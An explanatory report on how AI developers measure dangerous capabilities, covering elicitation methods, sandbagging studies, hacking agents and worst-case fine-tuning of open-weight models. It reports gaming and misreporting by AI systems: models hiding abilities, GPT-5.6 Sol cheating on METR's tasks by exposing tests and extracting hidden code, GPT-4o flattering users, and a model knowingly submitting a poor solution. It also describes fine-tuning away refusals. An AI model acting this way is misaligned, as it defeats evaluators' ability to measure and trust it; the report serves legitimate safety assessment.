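A model that has already had reasoning training can still be improved. *Policy of Thoughts* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a small set of added weights while the model works on each problem, using feedback on its attempts. On a coding benchmark, it raised one reasoning model's score from 55.2% to 63.7% and a larger one's from 76.8% to 84.9%. Anyone with access to the weights could use this method, which combines elements of fine-tuning a model and running it for longer.

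Longer thinking by itself does not always help. The models tested in *e3* (2025) gained almost nothing when their limit rose from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Yet the model in AISI's cyber tests kept improving far beyond that limit, so a plateau in one set of models and tasks does not reliably predict a plateau in another. Further training can also change how well a model uses the extra tokens. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B further, and the model then solved more of the problems that it had failed with little computation. The choice of training examples made a considerable difference. A flat curve therefore describes only the current model, and it may start rising again after somebody fine-tunes the model.

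### What a test result bounds

Davidson and colleagues conclude that safety evaluators should use the best enhancements available at the time and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model could do, because later enhancements may raise it. A developer can allow for this with a safety buffer, a deliberate gap between a model's measured capability and the level that would require a higher tier. The survey's example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and a threshold as met if it passed half the tasks.

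A developer could use the compute-equivalent gain to set a buffer. Suppose a higher tier starts at 60% on some test, and each tenfold increase in training computation has added 12 points. A developer that expects enhancements worth a factor of 10 before its next assessment should apply the higher tier's safeguards from 48%, and one that expects a factor of 100 should apply them from 36%. Davidson and colleagues don't say how wide a buffer should be, but they suggest tracking how quickly the best enhancements improve and whether their combined effect has a ceiling. A buffer that is too wide puts restrictions on models that may never need them.

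The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, recommends leaving room for better techniques, treating results as valid for a limited time, or both. The advantage of an expiry date is that evaluators only need to forecast how soon the improvement might become significant, not how large it will be.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, seems to take the opposite view. It defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on how badly a model will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be the number of security holes the model secretly inserts into its developer's code in a month. Evaluators build a test task that resembles the real danger, get the model to perform as well as it can on that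 task, and extrapolate from the result to the measure of risk.

The two positions are compatible because the bounds cover different things. A test can provide both the survey's lower bound on everything anyone might ever do with the model and Redwood Research's upper bound on what particular people and models will do under fixed conditions.

The upper bound holds only if several conditions are met. The deployment must keep the same model, tools and surroundings as the test. The testers must be at least as capable as the people they stand in for. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber and outmatch all the lone terrorists likely to misuse the model. The test task must be similar enough to the real danger for the results to extrapolate. The testers must also train away any tendency of the model to perform below its ability during the test,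 or show that such a tendency is unlikely.

The first two conditions fail for an open-weight model over any long period. Attackers will be able to use scaffolds and training methods that the research community develops later, and no team of testers can replicate the work of that whole community. For a hosted model, Redwood Research proposes treating the changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeating the tests as techniques advance, so that testers have the same published methods as attackers at each point. This works as long as the model stays secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can still restrict it after a bad result.

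A test score is a lower bound only if it reflects real ability, so the model must not have cheated or seen the answers in training. The people whose behaviour matters must also be able to use the model as the testers did. If testers use a version that never refuses, their result is a lower bound on what someone with the weights could do, but customers of the hosted version may never reach that level. Davidson and colleagues accept that a developer may need a smaller buffer if it monitors how customers use the model and can stop dangerous enhancements.

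### Recovering abilities that a model hides

Several groups have deliberately built models that hold back, then tested whether training can make them stop. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password and checked how much of the hidden performance came back. Because they had locked the models themselves, they knew the score they were trying to recover.

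On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred, perhaps because the model learns less from a single letter than from a full answer. Weak demonstrations were less effective, however many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens an assessment of Claude 3 in which Anthropic had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only reward correct answers, training often worked, but it depended on how good the model's visible answers were at the start, because a model that never produces a good answer can't be rewarded for one.

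Later work supports the main result and narrows it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues found that training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every model that was hiding an ability, but training on other tasks did not. The same training sometimes improved ordinary models, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), Le, Tan and Williams-King recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven locked models without changing any weights. They used two to five pairs of examples to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates honest answers from poor ones, then set it close to its honest value. A pattern learned from school science questions also released hidden knowledge about hazardous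 subjects. But the pattern depended on how the researchers had made the model hide its abilities, which testers of an unfamiliar model may not know.

These results make light fine-tuning on the test task a sensible part of any tier assessment. They also mean that somebody else may easily find an ability the testers miss. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes this point about latent abilities in general, and adds that a model's answers can look the same whether an ability is latent or missing.

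These experiments alone don't establish an upper bound. All the models hid their abilities because researchers had trained them to, and if a model did so for other reasons, its abilities might be harder to recover. Human demonstrations may also be the wrong guide for a model whose best methods differ from a person's. Redwood Research mentions, for example, a set of AI research tasks in which agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Greenblatt and colleagues also stress that recovering hidden abilities does not measure what new tools, scaffolds or large fine-tuning runs would add.

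### An unsuccessful measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The attempt failed because the model cheated too often. In one task it hid code in its draft submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) published three results, which differ only in how they treat these attempts:

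| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first figure probably understates the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had been unable to cheat. The second leaves out the cheating, which removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of its interval is more than five years of full-time work. The third includes credit for work the model didn't do and is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

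Part of the difficulty may come from the test. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same scaffold, but it believes the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The cheating is also evidence of capability, as was the break-in at Hugging Face.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks, and that it did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published account, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

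## A hacking agent improved for less than $36

Unlike Davidson and colleagues, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues ran their own experiment in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025). They studied hacking, a field that developers track as dangerous, and started with an open-weight model that could already solve some hacking puzzles. On a fixed budget of less than $36 of computation, they raised its success rate by more than 40%, mostly by letting the agent try again.

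### The model, the puzzles and the budget

The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, which has 32 billion parameters and specialises in programming. The researchers ran it in an existing scaffold, the NYU CTF Agent, in which the model issues a command and uses the result to choose the next one, for up to 20 rounds. They removed the model's option to give up early.

"CTF" stands for capture the flag, a type of security contest. Each puzzle hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind something like an encrypted message or a flawed program, and contestants win by submitting it. The main test used InterCode CTF, a set of 100 puzzles from a contest for high-school students. Wei and colleagues dropped ten that their agent could not possibly solve, mostly because the contest's servers had shut down. They used 54 of the rest for practice and 36 for the test, with a similar mix of difficulty in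 each group.

The budget was 8 GPU-hours, the equivalent of running one Nvidia H100 chip for eight hours. At Amazon's rental prices that came to less than $36, or about a dollar per test puzzle, not counting anyone's time. The researchers ruled out outside help, such as hints from people or a stronger model, so any gain would come from the model itself and from learning whether a flag was right.

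### Counting attempts with pass@k

With one attempt per puzzle, the original agent had an average success rate of 0.58. For several attempts, the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Researchers estimate it by making a larger number of attempts, n, and counting the successes, c. They then calculate how often a random selection of k attempts would contain at least one success:

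pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Wei and colleagues normally used 12 attempts. If the agent solves a puzzle in 3 of them, pass@1 is 3/12, or 0.25. The chance that two randomly chosen attempts both failed is 9/12 × 8/11, or about 0.55, so pass@2 is about 0.45. By the same method, pass@5 is 0.84. Pass@10 is 1 because only nine attempts failed, so any ten must include a success.

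A benchmark score is the average over all the puzzles. If the agent failed a second puzzle in all 12 attempts, the average for the two would be 0.125 with one attempt, 0.42 with five and 0.5 with ten or more. An agent can therefore have a high pass@k even if it is unreliable on many puzzles, as long as it occasionally solves them. The measure also assumes that somebody can tell which attempt worked.

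### Five kinds of change

The table shows the five changes Wei and colleagues tried, with results from their analysis of failed attempts. The top row has a range because they report two averages for the original agent.

| Change | What the agent had | Average number of puzzles unsolved, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| None | One attempt of up to 20 rounds | 15.1 to 16.2 |
| More attempts | Ten fresh attempts | 7.0 |
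| Prompt refinement | Ten attempts, with the model writing itself advice after each failure | 6.7 |
| More rounds | One attempt of up to 30 rounds | 15.1 |
| Self-training | One attempt, after fine-tuning on its own successes with the practice puzzles | 16.8 |
| Workflow refinement | One attempt, after the model had twice redesigned the scaffold's procedure | 13.2 |

Prompt refinement gave the best result within the budget. It raised the success rate by 40%, from 0.58 to about 0.81, or roughly eight more puzzles out of 36. It needs only one extra call to the model per attempt, and it helped most in the early attempts. After five attempts it left 8.0 puzzles unsolved, compared with 8.9 for plain repetition, but after ten the difference was 0.3 of a puzzle. The budget allowed at most 15 refined attempts or 33 plain ones.

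Extra rounds stopped helping at 40. The agent often got stuck on one idea, and in one run it repeated the same output from round 5 until it reached the 60-round limit.

For self-training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on its 33 successful attempts from a single run through the practice puzzles. The fine-tuning took 4.3 GPU-hours, or about a quarter of an hour on the 16 GPUs they used. They report that after five passes through these examples, the model beat the original on the test puzzles for every number of attempts they compared. But in their failure analysis, the average number of unsolved puzzles rose slightly, from 16.2 to 16.8, so the evidence that 33 examples helped is weak, although it would be notable if so few were enough. Ten passes improved the first attempt on the practice puzzles but made the model's attempts more alike, so it benefited less from repeated attempts.

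Workflow refinement did not change the model's weights. The model proposed new procedures for the scaffold, and the researchers tested each one on the practice puzzles. After two rounds, the agent no longer failed puzzles because the scaffold couldn't read its output, a problem that had caused 2.9 failures per run. Seven more rounds brought no further improvement on the test puzzles. Testing the proposed procedures took about 2 GPU-hours per round, so the budget allowed only about three rounds.

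### When an attacker can start again

Wei and colleagues argue that the danger from these changes depends on whether an attacker can return to the same starting point after a failure. They call a setting "non-stateful" (here, repeatable) if the attacker can, and "stateful" (here, one-shot) if the target keeps a record of what has happened. An attacker who has a copy of a program can study it on a private machine as often as the budget allows, and the program's owner never learns about the failures. A login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords is closer to one-shot, because every failure changes what the attacker can do next.

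In a repeatable setting, the attacker can combine many attempts with prompt refinement, and pass@k is the natural measure. In a one-shot setting, only pass@1 counts, so the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand on something that resembles the target. This takes more compute, and self-training used 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours, including collecting examples and running the final test. The gains were also smaller than in the repeatable setting. Workflow refinement raised the average number of solved puzzles from 19.8 to 22.8, or about 15%, and no other one-shot result in the table was better.

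Many real attacks fall between these two settings. An attacker may have one chance against a particular company but thousands of companies to choose from, all running the same software. Each failure uses up a target, but the attacker can still expect to succeed somewhere. A bank assessing its own risk should look at pass@1, but a developer setting a tier for a model that anyone can aim at any target has reason to look at pass@k as well. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing the two settings separately, increasing the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and publishing the evidence that it has stopped.

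### How much of the gain is repetition

The 40% figure compares an agent that has had many attempts with the same agent after one attempt. Ten attempts with no other change raise the success rate from 0.58 to 0.81, a gain of 39%. The advice the model wrote for itself adds less than one percentage point to that. Repetition also has diminishing returns, with the second attempt adding about 3.6 solved puzzles and the tenth only 0.3. The experiment is good evidence that a one-attempt test understates what attackers can do when they can retry, but much weaker evidence that the agent itself became better at hacking.

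Allowing only one attempt is a severe test for this kind of puzzle. *InterCode* (2023), which introduced the set, notes that such challenges typically call for trial and error from people as well as agents. Several assessors already allowed multiple attempts by the time of the experiment. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) gave simple agents five or ten attempts at the same puzzles. In a comparison of earlier work, Wei and colleagues list 12 attempts in OpenAI's assessment of o3 and o4-mini, and 30 in Anthropic's assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A tier based on 30 attempts would already account for most of the improvement the $36 bought. But none of the listed assessments tried prompt refinement, self-training or workflow refinement, so they could not have shown whether those methods mattered.

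The percentage gain also depends on the model and the puzzles. An agent that solved 90% of the puzzles at the first attempt could improve by at most 11%, however dangerous it was. For an agent that solves very few, a tiny improvement is a large percentage gain. Wei and colleagues ran the same agent on Cybench, the set of 40 harder exercises, and it solved 2.0 per run with 10 rounds and 2.6 with 20. That is a gain of 30%, but the agent still failed on more than nine exercises out of ten. On 200 puzzles from a university contest, it solved about 6.5 per run. More attempts raised the scores on both sets, but a small model that does well on school puzzles still solved few of the harder ones.

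Even so, the result is only a lower bound, because the researchers used simple methods and a very small budget. They point out that real attackers could add web browsing, human advice or more advanced training.

### Why checkable success matters

A flag is either right or wrong, so the agent gets immediate feedback on whether to continue. Wei and colleagues think much of real hacking gives the same kind of feedback, since an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked. They expect attackers to be willing to pay for many attempts because a successful attack can bring in a lot of money.

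Repeated attempts help much less when nobody can check the answer. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests how well agents organise scattered information. Combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra by consensus changed its average score by −0.2 points, and a majority vote changed it by +0.5, though both methods used three times as many tokens as a single run. Choosing the best of the three runs using the answer key added 4.5 points, so the runs included better answers that the agent had no good way to recognise.

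In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers tested the value of feedback more directly by letting six models submit answers repeatedly. The models learned either whether each answer was correct or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the extra submissions added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. The difference was smaller on a set of software engineering tasks, where they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. On three other benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference. Feedback may help less with coding because models can often check their code by running it.

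This could favour attackers over defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate*, larger budgets raised agents' scores on the offensive exercises in Cybench, but not meaningfully on a test of investigating attacks from security logs. Agents typically used the extra budget on offensive tasks to explore for longer and get more chances to recover from mistakes, while on defensive tasks they often used it to run more searches after they had already missed the important clue. The finding comes from one benchmark of each kind, and some defensive work, such as checking that a repair stops a known attack, is easy to verify. Still, a developer can't assume that extra computation will help both sides equally.

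For the same reason, the $36 result is only limited evidence about other hazards. Somebody planning to make a pathogen would need laboratory work and materials to test each protocol, rather than a program that checks it, and a failure may not reveal which step went wrong. More attempts by the model would produce more protocols without showing which worked.

### Larger budgets since 2025

Wei and colleagues found little benefit beyond 40 rounds, which was typical of models at the time. That changed around November 2025. In tests with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual test settings. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models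 gained less from the same increase.

AISI estimates that the most capable models, given 2.5 million tokens per task, have an 80% chance of finishing cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. This time horizon rises to about 14 hours with 50 million tokens. One of AISI's tests is a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these often matter most to a hazard tier.

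The token limit also affects how fast the field seems to be progressing. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that schedules its next assessment based on the slower trend could wait too long.

AISI nevertheless keeps the 2.5-million-token limit for some of its published time horizons. It explains that without the limit, models succeed too often to calculate a horizon from the existing tasks. The limit and a simple scaffold lower the scores, which keeps models comparable. This is reasonable for tracking progress, but a developer would be wrong to use the resulting figure to estimate what a determined attacker could do.

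Irregular suggests using the cost per success to decide when a larger budget is no longer worth testing. This is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and one run in five succeeds, each success costs $50. AISI reports that the cost per success first falls as the budget per run grows, because more runs succeed, and then rises as the agent uses tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point shows roughly what a sensible attacker would pay, though someone with a single valuable target might pay far more.

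### One long attempt or ten short ones

The comparison behind the 40% figure changes both the method and the budget, because ten attempts use more tokens than one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* isolates the effect of the method by keeping the total number of tokens fixed. It compares one long attempt with ten attempts that each get a tenth of the tokens, and counts a task as solved if any of the ten succeeds. The table gives the average success rates of six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, at the largest budget in the study.

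| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| TerminalBench (work in a computer's command line) | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Splitting the budget helped a lot with self-contained questions but only a little with tasks where the model has to build on its earlier work. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from the split than older ones. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although the study used only twelve problems from that benchmark.

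This part of the study did not include hacking tasks, but they resemble the command-line work. If they behave the same way, an assessor who copies the $36 experiment and gives a new model many short attempts but no long one may underestimate it. A developer testing a model for repeatable attacks would need to try both many short attempts and a long one.

### Tools and scaffolds

The $36 experiment did not change the agent's tools, but tools can let a model attempt tasks that it otherwise could not. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis connected language models to a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code that it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded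 in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

These results come from the model and its tools together, so they have no compute-equivalent gain. They also show how uneven a new ability can be. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, but the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished loading a washing machine. An assessor who tried only the laundry task would have concluded that language models could not operate the robot.

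A scaffold can also greatly improve a model's performance on a task it can already attempt. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds on turn-based games that come without instructions. The standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the other. At the low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

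The better scaffold also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000 at the highest reasoning setting. ARC Prize uses the standard scaffold because it treats models from all companies alike, which makes sense for a ranking. But a hazard tier based on the standard scaffold would have missed much of what the model could do for any customer who used the features OpenAI provides. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, so a gain of this size is unlikely in most real work.

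Specialised scaffolds do not always help. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared two widely used coding products with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, products that Anthropic and OpenAI each develop for their own models. Neither product performed significantly differently from METR's scaffold. METR compared them using bootstrapping, which draws many random samples from the results to see how often one side comes out ahead. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did so in only 14.5%.

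METR also raised Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens, which barely changed the preliminary result. But the products may have been at a disadvantage, because their makers designed them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR's connecting software also had some minor problems, and METR thought small changes might bring moderate improvements. Its earlier trials with other models had also shown no major advantage for the products.

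These findings are consistent with each other if newer models mainly need a scaffold to save their work and let them continue for a long time. Older models gained more from restarts, which can help an agent that is stuck on one idea. Newer models plan and correct their work more on their own, so a scaffold that imposes a plan helps them less. In one of METR's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. This explanation is an inference from a few tests on different tasks. AISI's study used only one scaffold, so it can't show how much a better one would have helped.

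*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the choice of scaffold changed a model's success rate by no more than 8 percentage points but changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. A more efficient scaffold might therefore cut the computing cost of an attack from $400 to $10, and many more people could afford to try it. An assessor who looks only at success rates would see little reason to re-test the model when such a scaffold appears.

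## Fine-tuning OpenAI's open-weight models to estimate the worst case

Wei and colleagues estimated what an attacker could do with a small model, simple methods and $36. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI estimated how dangerous a well-funded expert could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and then evaluated that version. Other developers of open-weight models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of what the model can do after someone retrains it.

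### Why OpenAI graded a version it never released

The case for this method rests on four premises:

1. A developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards and train it further.
3. The tier should therefore reflect what a capable modifier could produce.
4. The developer's own attempt is at least as good as anything others will manage later.

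If all four are true and the developer's version stays below the High threshold, nobody else can push the model over it.

Few people dispute that released weights can't be recalled. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

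The evidence that people can remove safeguards is also strong. A filter that runs alongside the model is trivial to switch off, and Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, so the main concern is highly motivated attackers.

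The third premise follows from the purpose of a hazard tier. The fourth is the weakest, because it is a prediction about other people's future work.

### An attacker with millions of dollars

OpenAI assumed that whoever modified the model would have technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. That would cost about $9 million at the rental price in the $36 experiment, so the assumed budget was at least a tenth of the cost of the original computation. The fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' survey typically cost less than 1% of the original computation.

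The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. They first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to almost zero without a loss of general ability. They then trained one version on specialist biology data with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges with a command line and a browser that was blocked from websites containing solutions. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was too far below High for more fine-tuning to matter.

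The team mainly compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already rated below High. If the fine-tuned model was no more capable than o3, it should be below High too. The team also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether the release would give attackers anything new.

### Large gains in biology and almost none in hacking

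A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. No safe test can measure this directly, so the team used written tests of the knowledge and problem-solving involved.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
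| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, significantly above the other open models |
| Tacit knowledge: multiple-choice questions on what people learn from experience | 80% | Below the experts, one point above o3, similar to Kimi K2 |
| Long-form questions about creating biological threats | 20% | Above the experts, below o3, similar to the other open models |

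The baselines are not simple averages. The 36.4%, for example, is the 80th percentile among 12 scientists with PhDs.

The results on the long-form questions show why it matters which version a developer tests. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and the use of the browser, so the original model already had much of the ability. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four more biology tests, in which the fine-tuned model scored about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

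Fine-tuning hardly changed the hacking results. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model improved by less than the margin of error and finished 3 percentage points behind o3. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. The browser was of little use, since the model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts and found something helpful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, rather than from a lack of security knowledge.

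The team also estimated what repeated attempts would achieve. They fitted this curve to the results on the professional challenges:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α accounts for similarity between attempts. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a smaller α means each extra attempt adds less. On this curve, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts in a repeatable setting, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

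OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area.

### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI invited METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. OpenAI says they made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11. Seventeen came from METR (2025), including requests to train the model on more tasks like ProtocolQA, to show how scores rise with more computation, and to separate refusals from genuine failures. OpenAI did all three, at least in part. It declined a recommendation to run every test with a scaffold that picks the best of several answers, because it expected little further gain.

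METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for rating a model High. It had asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not reveal them. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, but without the thresholds they can't tell how far either model was from High.

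The review was also narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It also did not ask about people modifying the model with more resources than it had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that model without paying for the retraining, regardless of who would be legally responsible for it.

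### Will later modifiers do better?

In August 2025, few others could probably have beaten OpenAI's attempt, because OpenAI used its most effective training methods and had specialist data that others lacked. The model had also been trained extensively in reasoning and tool use, which left less for anyone modifying it to add.

But Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were basic, and other researchers had improved results by letting an agent delegate work to copies of itself. They also didn't try further training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original data. Although OpenAI called the method a worst-case estimate, it said the hacking scores were likely "lower bounds on model capability".

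Later work suggests what OpenAI may have missed. The specialised training in *CyberFactory* almost doubled the score of a version of Qwen 3.5 on a security benchmark, whereas OpenAI's hacking data had barely improved gpt-oss-120b. The models and tests differ, so gpt-oss-120b might not improve as much, but the result shows that one unsuccessful attempt in 2025 is weak evidence that such training can't work. Samadi et al. and Kim et al. also improved the performance of gpt-oss-120b without any fine-tuning, though on tasks that weren't hazardous.

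People who modify a model after its release can also use distillation, which means training it on the output of another, usually stronger, model, called the teacher. The OpenAI team tried this, using successful hacking attempts by a precursor of o3 as training data, and saw no improvement. Much stronger teachers have since appeared. In 2025 OpenAI considered every model it had tested to be well below High in cybersecurity, but in September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model had reached Critical, the level above High. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, treats unauthorised copying of a model's abilities as a safety risk and describes defences against it. Those defences don't apply to open-weight teachers, which anyone can run privately.

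The premise is therefore reasonable for the first few months after a release and gets weaker with time. A rating based on worst-case fine-tuning needs a date and a safety buffer. The developer of an open-weight model has to choose the buffer before release, because it can't add access controls if a later test goes badly. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open-weight models should face stricter measures at lower capability levels than hosted ones. Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI, and it treats worst-case fine-tuning tests as a necessary step.

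A capable attacker in late 2026 would probably start with a newer open-weight model instead of spending millions of dollars improving gpt-oss-120b. This is one reason for developers to worry less about old models, since an outdated rating could make little difference to what attackers can do.

### Making weights harder to modify

A developer would not need to predict other people's efforts so precisely if it could make the weights resist modification. Most attempts have added this resistance after the main training run, and it has not lasted. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open-weight models against nine ways of tampering, notes that research on such defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, each of which is one update of the weights. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps. *Open-Weight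 LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) points to the same weakness.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning hazardous material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using a list of keywords to flag documents that might help someone develop a biological weapon. In one version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. In another, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored the ones it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

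The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out of the training data. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the other defences.

These figures are less reassuring given that the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The set of documents and test questions they used had cost its creators more than $200,000, and it contains only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. An attacker who already has the dangerous documents would not face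 that obstacle.

Supplying the missing material in the prompt restored the filtered models' ability to answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. The researchers did not connect the models to a live search engine, but a search tool would put the same kind of text into the prompt. They point out that a person could then read the text without the model's help. This is a fair point about single facts, but a model could still help combine many documents.

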